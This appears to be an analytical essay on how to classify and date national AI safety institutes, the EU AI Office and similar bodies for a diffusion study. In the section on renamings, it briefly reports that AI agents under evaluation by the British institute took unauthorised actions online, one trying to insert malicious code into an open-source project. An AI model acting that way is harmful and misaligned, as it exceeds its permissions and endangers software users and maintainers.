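Excluding the EU limits the list to national governments but omits the AI Office, one of the world's earliest AI safety bodies. Counting the EU in place of its members keeps the Office but omits the separate decisions of the French and German governments. Counting the EU alongside its members keeps all three events but counts France and Germany twice, once as part of the EU and once in their own right. These three methods give similar totals, while crediting all 27 members with the Office more than triples them.

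### The false jump

On 20 February 2024 only the three first-wave countries had institutes. If the EU counts once, in place of its members, the total rises to four the next day, and the hazard for that day is 1/164, or 0.6%. If all 27 members count as adopters instead, the total rises to 30 and the hazard is 27/190, or 14.2%. The second method makes one Commission decision, signed by a single commissioner, Thierry Breton, look like 27 governments following the British example at once.

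Counting the 27 states separately would distort the analysis of what causes adoption, as well as the adoption curve. By late 2026 they would make up 77% of all adopters, so anything they had in common in 2024, such as wealth, geography or trade with one another, would appear to cause adoption. A standard model would also treat the 27 entries as independent evidence, which would make its estimates look far more certain than they are.

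France and Germany would leave the risk set in February 2024 as well. The French evaluation centre, which Petropoulos dates to July 2024, and the institute that Germany decided to found more than two years later could then no longer count as adoptions. The coder would have invented 25 national adoptions and misdated the two real ones. Adding the French and German bodies back as new events would make the dataset worse, since it would then contain 37 adoptions by 35 countries.

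There is a case for crediting all 27 member states, since the Office's powers apply in each of them and their governments helped negotiate the law behind those powers. A count of countries covered by a body that can inspect advanced models should include all 27. A diffusion study, however, tracks who decided to create such a body, and the member states did not each decide that. Many of them have been slow even with simpler duties under the AI Act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance.

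### When members found their own bodies

Counting members separately requires a rule for which bodies qualify as a member's own. Ireland, for example, established an AI Office of Ireland in July 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *First head of Ireland's AI Office appointed* (2026) describes the office's job as coordinating the implementation of the AI Act in Ireland, and the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026) calls the Irish law behind it a "technical implementing measure" for the EU regulation. A coder who had accepted the EU AI Office might still accept the Irish one because of its name. If such bodies count, the dataset could slowly fill with offices that exist because of EU law, and the false jump in adoption would return as a false gradual rise. A member's body should count only if it evaluates advanced models and EU law did not require the government to create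 it.

France and Germany pass the second part of that test, but their decisions were not independent of the Office. Pralle and colleagues report that the German government wants its institute to complement the EU's system, with a "purely non-regulatory mandate" distinct from the Office's enforcement work. By early August 2026 the German body was already in contact with the Office. Germany was therefore choosing what to add to an existing European body, a different choice from the one Japan or Canada faced.

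A member state might see less need for a national institute because the Office already tests models and represents the Union abroad, or it might want its own experts so that it can work with the Office or have a say in what it does. In the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, all four members outside the Union had created or promised an institute by April 2024. Of the three inside it, France had an evaluation centre that summer, Germany took until June 2026, and Italy does not appear to have founded one. This fits the idea that the Office reduced the need for national institutes, but seven countries are far too few to establish it, and the German and Italian governments may have had other reasons to wait.

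For a study of why national governments act, it is probably best to drop the EU as an adopter and record the Office as a condition that applies to all 27 members from 2024. Researchers can then estimate whether being covered by the Office makes a member more or less likely to create a national institute. Only two such institutes exist so far, so the estimate would be very uncertain. The fourth treatment suits a descriptive list of where institutes exist, as long as its 11 entries are not treated as 11 independent decisions.

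## How should designated agencies, hosted units and self-declared counterparts be classified?

The EU AI Office is hard to classify because it combines a safety unit with a regulator. Most other bodies are hard to classify because of how they came about. Some governments built a new team, some gave an existing organisation an extra title, and at least one has sent a representative to the Network without having an institute. A dataset that codes all of these as 1 treats them as the same decision, although hiring staff for a new unit costs a government much more than announcing a new title for an existing one.

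To sort these bodies, a coder can first ask whether a government, through a public act, created a body for AI safety or gave an existing one that role. If it did, the coder then asks whether the result was a new unit with its own staff, which may sit in a ministry or another agency. If there is no new unit, one or more existing organisations have the role. If there was no public act, the country may still have an office that attends Network meetings or an organisation that claims the role for itself.

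The table below sorts eleven countries this way. The running total is the number of countries that count as adopters in late 2026 if the coder accepts that form and every form above it.

| Form | Defining test | Cases | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New unit in a ministry | The government creates a named unit with its own staff inside a ministry | UK; Australia since its institute opened | 2 |
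| Hosted institute | The government creates such a unit inside an existing agency | US, Japan, South Korea | 5 |
| Designated body | The government gives the role to one existing organisation | Singapore | 6 |
| Consortium | The government gives several existing organisations a shared role and name | France, India, Canada | 9 |
| Representative without an institute | An official or ministry represents the state in the Network | Kenya; Australia before its institute | 10 |
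| Self-declared counterpart | An organisation claims the role without a public act of government | China | 11 |

The totals leave out the EU AI Office and Germany's institute, which had barely begun work by August 2026. They also assume that Kenya has not founded an institute since 2025. The count more than doubles from the second row to the last. The rows are ordered roughly from most government effort to least, based on a judgment about typical cases, but a well-funded consortium could easily do more than a small hosted unit.

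### New units

The British institute is the standard example of a new unit in a ministry, but it began as a taskforce. According to Araujo and colleagues, the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the institute in November. Requiring institutes to start from nothing would exclude it, so it makes more sense to ask whether the government built the unit for this work and gave it its own staff. The taskforce passes this test because its purpose from the start was to concentrate the government's efforts on the most advanced models.

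A coder who only has to record whether Britain has an institute can ignore the limits on what it can examine, although critics could object that a unit inside a ministry has little independence and few rights. The institute's access to models rests on voluntary agreements with the developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in October 2026 that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A month earlier, the institute had reported that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

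Australia now belongs in the same class. Its AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and has its own technical specialists. The institute's partners include the national science agency, CSIRO, and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, reports that the AI Safety Institute is working with the Gradient Institute on risks from interactions between AI agents, and with CSIRO on keeping AI systems aligned with users' goals.

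A coder could mistake another Australian body for the country's AI safety institute. The government set up an Office of AI on 15 July 2026, but the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page describes its job as coordinating new legislation, including energy and water rules for data centres. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported that the government also proposed an AI safety regulator in November, after an AI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. If the regulator is created, a coder will need to check whether it replaces the institute or works beside it.

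The hosted institutes differ from these two mainly in being part of an existing organisation. The American one is in NIST, the Japanese one in the Information-technology Promotion Agency and the South Korean one in the country's electronics research institute. A host already has offices, a legal basis and often some relevant experts, so a government can start quickly and cheaply. Araujo and colleagues report that the American institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff in 2024.

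A hosted institute may be just a second name for work the host's employees were already doing. A coder can check whether the unit has its own head and staff and whether it produces work in its own name. Japan's institute has a secretariat of about 30 people. South Korea's has tested, with Singapore's, whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks.

Any sensible rule that counts units in ministries would also count hosted ones. The distinction may still help explain why some governments moved faster, since a government with a suitable agency had less to build. Recording it takes some care, because Araujo and colleagues place Japan's institute under the government's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation in one passage and in the Information-technology Promotion Agency in another. A coder who saw only the first passage would probably misclassify Japan.

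### Existing bodies with a new role

Singapore's Digital Trust Centre is the clearest case of a designated body, yet Singapore's own descriptions of it fit three different classes. The digital agency IMDA calls the centre "designated". The centre says it "also houses" the Singapore AI Safety Institute, which sounds like a host and its unit. The institute's website describes a partnership in which IMDA handles policy and relations with foreign institutes and the centre provides the technical arm, which would make the institute a small consortium.

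Designation still fits best. The institute's website lists no head, staff or budget separate from those of the two organisations behind it, so there is no sign of a new unit. The centre also existed before the government gave it the role.

One argument for counting designated bodies is fairness. A small country with a capable research centre has no reason to build a second one, and a rule that required a new unit would wrongly record that country as having done nothing. The argument against is that a government that wants a seat at international meetings can give a title to any university centre without doing anything more. Coders can distinguish this from a real commitment only by looking at what followed the designation.

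Consortia raise the same doubt on a larger scale. India announced its institute in January 2025, and IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) set out a "hub and spoke model". The hub is in the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, and universities, research institutions and companies join it to take up projects. IndiaAI later described the institute as established and invited organisations to become partners. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported that the institute was connecting universities, start-ups, companies and ministries, and that work on tools and frameworks had begun.

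India has a good claim to be counted, because the government founded the institute publicly and placed it in one of its own programmes. But the spokes already existed and might have done the same research without a hub. Araujo and colleagues raised this problem about a Chinese network in 2024. They could not tell whether the network had contributed to the projects on its website or whether these were work that its members "would have done anyway". A coder can check any consortium for this problem by looking for a project that the hub commissioned, paid for or ran. India's plan at least provides for such projects.

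A consortium differs only slightly from a hosted institute with partners. Japan's institute also gives work to outside bodies, but it has a substantial secretariat. If India's hub acquired a comparable staff, it would belong in the second row of the table.

France poses a different problem because a coder may find two bodies there. Araujo and colleagues counted its AI Evaluation Center in October 2024. Eight months later, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) grouped France with Canada and India as countries whose institutes bring existing institutions together under one mandate. The coder has to decide whether the French coalition continued the evaluation centre, in which case France had an institute in 2024, or was a separate creation. If it was separate, France adopted later unless the centre qualifies by itself.

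### A seat without an institute

Segun, Adams and colleagues note in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) that Kenya joined the Network in 2024 and sent its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo. But they found no dedicated AI safety institute or office anywhere in Africa. One obstacle they mention is a shortage of computing power, which makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated tests on advanced models, a core part of what many institutes do.

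Kenya has sent an envoy and has a policy plan, but neither can examine a model, so the natural coding is 0 for having an institute and 1, in a separate column, for belonging to the Network. Of the 41 African countries covered by the Global Index on Responsible AI, Kenya was the only one with evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy and reliability in government policy, in government action and outside government. The index's data stop in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, so they show an interest in the subject from before there were any institutes to join.

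Australia was in a similar position until November 2025, although its industry department had more under way. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) is a ministerial briefing from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, released through a freedom of information request. Officials cleared it on 24 November 2025, the day before the government announced the institute. In it, they told ministers that the unit for international engagement on AI safety was already in place, along with the beginnings of a system for monitoring risks and harms. They said that recruitment and new computer systems would take several more months, and that the institute would be able to test frontier models itself by 30 April 2026.

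Before the announcement, Australia lacked the testing that most readers have in mind when they ask whether a country has an AI safety institute, though one could argue from this briefing that it already had an institute in all but name. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the ministers Ayres and Charlton also presented the institute as something new, promising a body that would evaluate emerging capabilities, deliver technical assessments and publish research.

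### Inferring an institute from membership

In August 2025, three months before that announcement, Segun and colleagues wrote that Australia and every other Network member except Kenya had "already established a dedicated AI Safety Institute". But their introduction lists institutes in only seven jurisdictions, and neither France nor Australia is among them.

The paper's next sentence cites a report that could have corrected the mistake. That report, published by CSIS in October 2024 on the different forms that institutes take, had found Australia's plans as unclear as Kenya's. The paper makes an exception only for Kenya, probably because its authors were writing about Africa and had looked closely at that country. The paper's case for an African institute does not depend on the Australian detail, but a dataset might depend on it.

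Suppose a coder in August 2025 had recorded an institute for every member of the Network. If the EU AI Office, Singapore's centre and the consortia all count, eight of the ten entries would have been right, and those for Kenya and Australia would have been wrong. India, which had founded an institute but did not belong to the Network, would have been missing. Because one of the false entries offsets the omission, the total would have been only one above the true figure of nine, and a coder who checked only the total could easily have missed the three errors.

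Inferring institutes from Network membership also gives the wrong dates. It would put Australia's adoption at November 2024 at the latest, when the Network first met, which is a year too early. More importantly, it would hide the fact that Australia joined the Network before founding its institute. In a transcript from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Ayres called the institute a commitment that Australia had signed up to in Seoul in May 2024. That overstates the Seoul Statement, which only commended efforts to create or expand such bodies. Still, his remark suggests that joining an international group may have put some pressure on Australia to found an institute. Researchers who infer institutes from membership cannot test this, because membership and adoption always have the same date in their data.

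*AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 note on OECD.AI, the OECD's website on AI policy, handled the matter better. It appeared soon after the Seoul summit, when ten countries and the European Union backed the planned Network, and it named four of those countries as having "yet to announce a dedicated body": France, Italy, Germany and Australia. This is very useful to a coder, because governments rarely state that they have no institute, and most zeros in a dataset rest only on a failed search.

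The note listed five countries with institutes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Singapore) and added the EU's safety unit. It included Canada, although Canada had done little by then beyond promising money. South Korea was neither on this list nor in the group of four, so a reader who assumed that every country outside that group had an institute would have counted South Korea, whose government had only announced one. A coder should therefore have a third value, "no evidence either way", for any country that a source doesn't mention.

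### China's self-declared counterpart

The China AI Safety and Development Association began work in public in February 2025, alongside the Paris summit. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language sources, describe it as a coalition. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. It mainly represents China in international discussions but also advises the government. It does not appear to test models itself.

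Coders can easily confuse the association with the Chinese AI Safety Network, which Araujo and colleagues left out of their count in 2024. The association's Chinese name makes this more likely because it translates as a "research network" on AI development and safety. A coder who merged the two would date the Chinese counterpart to 2024 and assume that Araujo and colleagues had excluded the association, which did not yet exist.

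There are good reasons to count the association. It was presented at a public event and in an English-language newspaper article as China's version of an AI safety institute, and Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claim of government support credible. Several members have tested advanced models, including for whether the models could help someone make dangerous chemicals. The association is also concerned with catastrophic risks, as the first institutes were, while some newer institutes focus more on issues such as privacy and bias.

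The main objection is that no outsider can say exactly how the association relates to the Chinese government. Singer and colleagues define AI safety institutes as government-backed organisations, so whether China has one depends on this relationship, which is the point they were least able to establish. The association's members also carry out the tests and remain independent, so it is hard to see what the association adds beyond representing them jointly abroad.

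Singer and colleagues compare the association's structure to that of the consortia in France, Canada and India, which it closely resembles. It has a separate row in the table only because there is no known public act by which the government gave it the role. If a Chinese ministry published such an act, the association would move up two rows, even if its work stayed the same. This is reasonable in a diffusion study, which records government decisions and needs evidence that one was made, though it would look odd in a study of what each body can do.

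Comparing China with Kenya helps check whether a coder is consistent. The association's main job is to represent China abroad, and Kenya's envoy represents Kenya in the Network, so a coder who counts China because of that role should also count Kenya. The coder could instead count China because of the expertise of the association's members. That would exclude Kenya, which lacks technical capacity, but the coder would then need to apply the same test to Singapore and India.

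Most studies of adoption should code China as 0 in the main analysis and as 1 in a second version, to show how much the results depend on that choice. A researcher studying how ideas about AI safety spread might do the reverse. Singer and colleagues regard the Chinese association as evidence that such ideas can spread between very different political systems and take a different form in each. A researcher who counts only bodies that take the British form could not detect this.

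### Does designation change anything?

Whether a designated body should count depends largely on whether designation changes the organisation. If it carries on as before, the government has adopted only a label, not an institute. Outside observers can check for four signs of real change: new tasks in the body's mandate, new money, new staff, and new kinds of output. Each needs to be compared with a baseline, because an active research centre will have recent work to show with or without designation. For Singapore, the baseline is the Digital Trust Centre's original 2022 brief.

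| Sign | Before designation | After designation | Change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Research on trust technologies, including ways to evaluate the trustworthiness of AI systems | Adds methods for testing AI models, safe design, content assurance and input to AI governance | Yes, though the two overlap |
| Money | A S$50 million grant from October 2022 | The same grant | None visible |
| Staff | A goal of training 100 digital trust specialists | The same goal, with no published headcount for the institute | Unknown |
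| Outputs | Research, and testing tools made by IMDA | Joint tests with foreign institutes and studies of AI agents | Yes |

The centre's written mandate changed when it was designated as the institute. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes both roles. The centre was originally meant to research privacy and trust, help companies bring new ideas to market, and give them a safe environment for testing ways to share data. As the institute, it took on four AI research areas and the task of working with foreign institutes on the science of AI safety. Its original mandate already covered evaluating AI systems, so the designation extended existing work.

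There is no comparable evidence about funding. Araujo and colleagues put the 2022 grant at about US$37 million and called the current funding "unclear", and the institute still names no other source. Singapore may have paid for the new role through IMDA's ordinary budget, which the institute's own description would not show. The institute's staffing is also unclear. A coder should enter both funding and staffing as unknown, because scoring them 0 would penalise Singapore for publishing little.

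The outputs of Singapore's institute are the best evidence that its work changed after the designation, because little of what it has produced would fit a brief about privacy and data sharing. In November 2024, six months after the designation, its experts helped to lead the Network's first joint test. The institute has since worked with Japan's institute on translating local safety benchmarks and with Canada's on whether AI models judge answers consistently across languages. It also studies how people become emotionally dependent on AI systems or hand over their thinking to them.

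Some of this might have happened without the designation. IMDA was working on AI tests before then, and it already had AI Verify, a toolkit for testing companies' AI systems, when the centre was launched in June 2022. The government could have sent IMDA's specialists to the Network without designating an institute, much as Australia's industry department took part before Australia had one. Joint tests within the Network are therefore weak evidence for designation, since a member can contribute to them without an institute.

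The studies with individual countries are somewhat stronger evidence, because foreign institutes look for a counterpart to work with and designation gave them one. Companies may also look for such a counterpart. TechNode Global reports that in 2026 IMDA signed an agreement with Microsoft that gives the institute a part in exploring a framework for trusted access to frontier AI models. If that led Singapore to test advanced models before their release, it would be the clearest sign so far that the designation had changed what the country can do.

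A workable rule is to count a designation only if the mandate changed and at least one of the other three signs appeared within a year. Both are required because a mandate can change only on paper, and new outputs could come from the body's old role. The time limit matters because almost any organisation will do something new eventually. Singapore qualifies because of its changed mandate and the joint test of November 2024. If the rule required new money or new staff, Singapore's status would be unknown, and the running total in the first table would stay at five until someone found the figures.

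The same signs can be checked in Australia, where the government undoubtedly created a new unit. Its institute received new goals and recruited technical staff. Ayres promised that the government's mid-year budget update would fund it fully, though he declined to give a figure. It has since begun research with two partners. All four signs are present or at least promised, compared with two in Singapore. This suggests that the signs can be used to distinguish a new unit from a new title. It also suggests that Singapore's designation changed less than the founding of Australia's institute did, even though Singapore acted 18 months earlier and had carried out joint tests before Australia had an institute.

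## Which event marks adoption, and which event ends it?

A coder who has accepted Singapore's designated centre or Australia's new unit as an AI safety institute still has to decide when the country adopted it. Governments rarely create an institute on a single day. A minister promises one, officials sign a decision, staff arrive, other governments invite the new body to a meeting, and eventually it tests a model. Any of these events could count as adoption, and a coder would look for each in a different kind of document.

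### Five dating rules

| Rule | A country adopts on the day that … | Proof | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | its government first publicly commits itself to create or designate a named body | A speech, press release or summit statement | Intention |
| Legal creation | a law, decree, decision or other formal act creates the body or gives it its mandate | The text of the act | Authority |
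| Operational start | the body first shows defined signs of working, such as a head in post, staff or a published evaluation | Appointment notices, staff figures or the evaluation itself | Capacity |
| Membership | the Network first lists it publicly as a member | A dated membership list | Recognition |
| Functional equivalence | any public body in the country first does the defined work, whatever its name or legal form | Test results, methods and technical reports | Activity |

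The announcement date is usually the easiest to find, because governments publicize it. It is also close to the moment of decision, which matters for judging whether one government reacted to another. But an institute is easy to promise, and a summit gives ministers a reason to promise one before they have worked out the details.

The coder also has to decide how firm the promise must be. Pralle and colleagues describe Germany's June 2026 decision as carrying out a commitment it made in Seoul two years earlier. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper by the German digital industry association Bitkom, describes the Seoul summit similarly. If the coder accepted this interpretation, all eleven signatories of the Seoul Statement, including Italy, would count as having announced an institute on 21 May 2024. If the coder requires a named body, the statement's loose wording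 doesn't count as a promise.

The main danger in coding legal creation is that a coder will read "legal" as "statutory". Many institutes are based on administrative acts, which ministers or agencies can adopt without a new law. CSIS reports that leading AI companies wrote to the US Congress in July and October 2024 asking it to give the American institute a statutory basis. By then the institute had been working for months without one. Germany's institute is based on a decision by the National Security Council, a government committee that the chancellor chairs.

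A rule that required a statute would exclude the United States in 2024 and Germany in 2026. The EU AI Office would be one of the few bodies to qualify, because of the AI Act, but Petropoulos does not regard it as an institute. A coder should accept administrative acts, but these are harder to document because governments often publish only a summary. Pralle and colleagues write that the German decision "seems to refer mainly to" cybersecurity, which suggests that they did not have its full text.

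Most readers want to know when a government became able to examine a model, and the operational date comes closer to telling them. But a coder could take "operational" to mean anything from one appointed director to a published test. The Centre for Future Generations dates the American institute's leadership to 2 February 2024 and its first head of AI safety to 74 days later, or 16 April. Either could be the operational date. Using this date also favours governments that publish a lot. An institute that reported only to its country's security services might appear in the data years late or not at all.

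Membership in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the best documented event, since there is one official list, but it depends on what other governments decide. Signing the Seoul Statement was neither necessary nor sufficient for founding membership, since Kenya became a founding member without signing, while Germany and Italy signed but were not founding members.

The same applies to the Paris Declaration of November 2026. The Dutch government lists nine governments as signatories. Five of them (Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) were not among the Network's ten members in July 2026, and six of the ten members did not sign.

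Functional equivalence is the only rule that counts bodies regardless of their label, so it can include a cybersecurity agency or a regulator that does the work of an institute. But there may be no clear event that marks adoption. An agency's work on AI usually grows out of its older work, so the coder has to choose the first report or test that seems substantial enough. The adoption date then depends on that threshold and on which old documents are still available. It may also fall years before any minister considered the matter, which is a problem for a diffusion study because it needs a decision that another government could have influenced.

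### Germany under the five rules

Germany's main events fall within three months, but not in the order a coder might expect. The National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute. Rhein-Zeitung's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*, a news agency report from that day, noted that the institute had no name yet and would begin as a "virtual" institution. It would draw on two existing authorities, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency.

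In early August, a digital ministry spokesperson confirmed that a "nucleus" formed from these two authorities was already operational, according to Pralle and colleagues. The formal announcement followed on 31 August. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* reported that the institute had started work in Berlin, without a photo call, under the name AISI Deutschland.

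The table gives Germany's date under a lenient and a strict reading of each rule, as of November 2026.

| Rule | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 8 June 2026, the first public commitment | Later in summer 2026, when the body had a name |
| Legal creation | 8 June 2026, the council's decision | Not yet, because the institute has no legal form of its own |
| Operational start | Early August 2026, when a spokesperson called the nucleus operational | Not yet, because there is no known published evaluation |
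| Membership | Not yet | Not yet |
| Functional equivalence | Before June 2026, through the BSI | Not yet, because there is no known test of an advanced model |

Germany's formal announcement came 84 days after the decision and several weeks after the nucleus had reportedly started work. A coder who used the date of that announcement would conclude that Germany had an institute in operation before its government had promised one. The announcement rule avoids this error by using the date of the first public commitment, 8 June.

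The institute's lack of a name on 8 June is a smaller problem, and 8 June is still the better date. The rule requires a name in order to exclude vague promises, and in June the government had already described the institute's tasks and named the two authorities that would run it. Read literally, the rule would make the coder wait until the government used a name. That could be 31 August, or the day of a Franco-German agreement covering the "newly established" DE-AISI, which Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* (2026) reported before the August announcement.

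Inconsistent names can also cause coding errors. Bitkom and The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* call the body an AI Security Institute, while Pralle and colleagues call it the AI Safety and Security Institute. It has also been called AISI Deutschland, so one organisation had three names in three months. Searching for only one name would miss some of the evidence, but a coder who searches for all three might record more than one body.

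The June decision is enough to count Germany as an adopter, because it gave the institute its mandate. The government has not decided on the institute's permanent legal form, and in July it told parliament that it could not yet give details. Pralle and colleagues favour a limited company owned by the federal government, on the model of SPRIND, the state agency that funds high-risk inventions. SPRIND has had its own act of parliament since 2023, which lets it pay staff more than comparable federal employees and carry over part of its budget each year. Waiting for such a law before counting Germany would be too strict, because the same rule would exclude units that sit inside a ministry, as the British institute does.

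The evidence for the operational date is weaker. Both August reports rest on statements from the responsible ministries, and neither names a director or gives staff numbers. When the government announced the decision in June, digital minister Karsten Wildberger said the institute's experts should quickly test new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In late October mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, a report on the government's answers to parliamentary questions, noted that the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had run no tests of its own. The BSI is only half of the nucleus, so this doesn't prove that the institute had tested nothing. It does suggest that "operational" in August meant only that officials had begun to work together, not that they could examine a model.

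Most of the uncertainty about functional equivalence also comes from the BSI. According to the June agency report, the BSI had already carried out tasks in this field and had attended an international meeting on AI standards in Seoul the previous December. On the lenient reading, Germany therefore adopted an institute at some unknown point before it decided to have one, which is reasonable if the study is about what governments can do but odd if it is about their decisions. The Seoul meeting should not count as evidence of membership in the Network, which met in San Diego that December.

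Germany does not appear to have joined the Network. Pralle and colleagues say only that its joint statements with Britain and France indicate an intention that it should join. The Network's July 2026 list did not include Germany, and no later announcement of its admission could be found. Germany also did not sign in Paris, though signing would not have made it a member. The correct entry is "not a member as of November 2026", with the date included because Germany's status could soon change.

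The institute was still at an early stage that month. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, proposed that the government gradually develop it into an independent institution with a clear mandate and enough resources. The association has an interest here because it wants inspection companies to have a role in testing AI, but its proposal would make little sense if the institute were already independent.

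Coders should also avoid dating events by a source's publication date, which can place them too early or too late. The report by Pralle and colleagues first appeared online on 19 August but describes the announcement of 31 August, because the page was revised as late as October. On 3 September, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) described four cities as competing to host the institute, three days after the government had chosen Berlin for the first phase. That description was partly right, because the site for the second phase was still open.

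### The British taskforce and the institute

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. If the two count as one body, Britain had the beginnings of an institute more than six months before the Bletchley summit; otherwise, it had none until the summit.

Published sources disagree about when the British institute began. CSIS dates it to November 2023. The Centre for Future Generations says the institute's leadership was appointed on 24 April and 18 June 2023, and notes that it was then a taskforce. The Centre also says the institute produced a progress report 81 days "after it was founded". Counting from 18 June, that is 7 September 2023, nearly two months before an institute of that name existed.

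Good evidence supports treating the taskforce and the institute as one body. They had the same purpose, and the Centre for Future Generations counts the researchers who joined the taskforce that summer as the institute's early hires. Treating the taskforce as a separate body would also produce a strange dataset, in which Britain either adopted twice or abandoned one AI safety body and founded another during the same summit.

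The best argument for counting the taskforce and the institute as two bodies is that other governments had no "AI safety institute" to copy in April 2023, when the term was not yet in use for a government body. After the Bletchley summit, they copied the institute rather than the taskforce.

These arguments are about different questions, so a coder can accept both. Britain had one body, which began in April 2023. If the study is about the spread of AI safety institutes as a kind of institution, Britain's adoption dates from November 2023. If the study is about capacity, the operational rule gives June 2023, when the taskforce had a leader, or September, when it published its first report. Britain's operational date is then earlier than its announcement date, which a coder should not "correct" as a data error.

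A coder who dates Britain's adoption to April 2023 does not have to date Singapore's to June 2022, because the British taskforce, unlike Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, already had the job that the institute would later do.

If British and American adoption are both dated to November 2023, neither country can have followed the other, but if British adoption is dated to April, the American institute counts as a possible response to the British one in a standard model.

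### Where the clock starts

Dates also matter when researchers compare how quickly institutes got to work. In a 2024 analysis for the Centre for Future Generations, Petropoulos used such a comparison to argue that the EU AI Office was not a real institute. He counted from the day each body announced its senior leadership. The British body had published its progress report and hired research leads by day 81, and the American one had hired Paul Christiano as head of AI safety by day 74. Two senior posts at the EU AI Office had been vacant for more than 104 days.

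He then considered measuring from the date each body was funded and announced. By that measure, the EU AI Office fell a further 40 days behind the American institute and a further 80 behind the British one. The table adds these figures to the gaps from his first comparison. The totals are minimums because the European posts were still empty when he wrote.

| Start of the clock | EU behind the US | EU behind the UK |
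|---|---|---|
| Leadership announced | 104 − 74 = 30 days | 104 − 81 = 23 days |
| Body funded and announced | 30 + 40 = 70 days | 23 + 80 = 103 days |

On the second clock, the Office's lag behind the United States more than doubles and its lag behind Britain more than quadruples. The country it trails by more also changes. These differences come entirely from the choice of clock, since the three bodies' actions are the same under both.

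Petropoulos did not publish the dates behind the 40 and 80 days, and the second figure is hard to reproduce. His two British dates are 55 days apart. For the Office to fall a further 80 days behind, the count would have to start 55 + 80 = 135 days before 24 May 2024, the launch date he used. That would be 10 January, two weeks before the European Commission signed the founding decision. Counting from the signature on 24 January gives an extra gap of 121 − 55 = 66 days, and counting from 21 February, when the decision took effect, gives 93 − 55 = 38 days.

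Even the start date for his first count is uncertain. The text of his analysis gives 24 May as the Office's launch, but the table in the same document gives 29 May, and the Office was not due to start work until 16 June. The 104 days counted from 24 May become 99 if counted from 29 May and 81 if counted from 16 June. The British taskforce also took 81 days to produce its progress report.

His conclusion that the Office was slow holds whichever starting date is used, because it still had no head of safety. The size of the delay, however, depends on that date. The three bodies' milestones also differ in kind, since one is a progress report, one is a senior hire and one is a pair of vacancies. Anyone measuring set-up speed should use the same starting and finishing events for every institute, even if that means leaving some institutes out.

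### Renamings and exits

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Wählisch writes that the American institute's mission changed along with its name, putting greater weight on national security, innovation and American competitiveness. He takes this as a warning to Germany that a new government can redirect an institute without closing it.

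A coder can record such a change in three ways. The adoption may *end*, in which case the country returns to the risk set and could adopt again. It may *continue*, with a note that the name changed. Or a new body may *replace* the old one, in which case the country remains an adopter but the dataset gains a second organisation. No published test for making this choice in the case of AI safety institutes could be found. A simple one would ask about mandate, staff and legal identity:

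- Mandate: is evaluating advanced AI systems for safety or security risks still part of the body's job?
- Staff: did most of the technical staff stay?
- Legal identity: is the body still in the same organisation, or did a formal act name it as the successor?

The adoption ends when no public body holds the mandate. It continues if the mandate remains and either the staff or the legal identity carries over. If the mandate remains but the staff and the legal identity are both new, the old body has been replaced. The mandate comes first because if a ministry kept every employee but gave them unrelated work, it would be hard to say that the country still had an AI safety institute.

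| Change | Mandate | Staff | Legal identity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British taskforce to institute, November 2023 | Kept | Apparently kept | Kept | Continues |
| British "Safety" to "Security", February 2025 | Kept | No sign of a break | Kept | Continues |
| American institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | Kept, with new priorities | Unknown | Kept, inside NIST | Continues |

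The British case is fairly easy because the institute kept doing the job it had in 2023, testing advanced systems for dangerous behaviour. Wählisch recounts that in July 2026, 17 months after the renaming, AI agents that the institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The episode reflects poorly on the institute, which had given the agents internet access and had not actively monitored them, but it shows that the testing had continued.

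The American case is less certain because the institute's mission changed along with its name. However, the centre was still in NIST in May 2026, when MeriTalk described it as the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models. It is not clear how many of the original technical staff remained, but the test does not depend on this, since an unchanged host and a surviving mandate are enough for adoption to continue.

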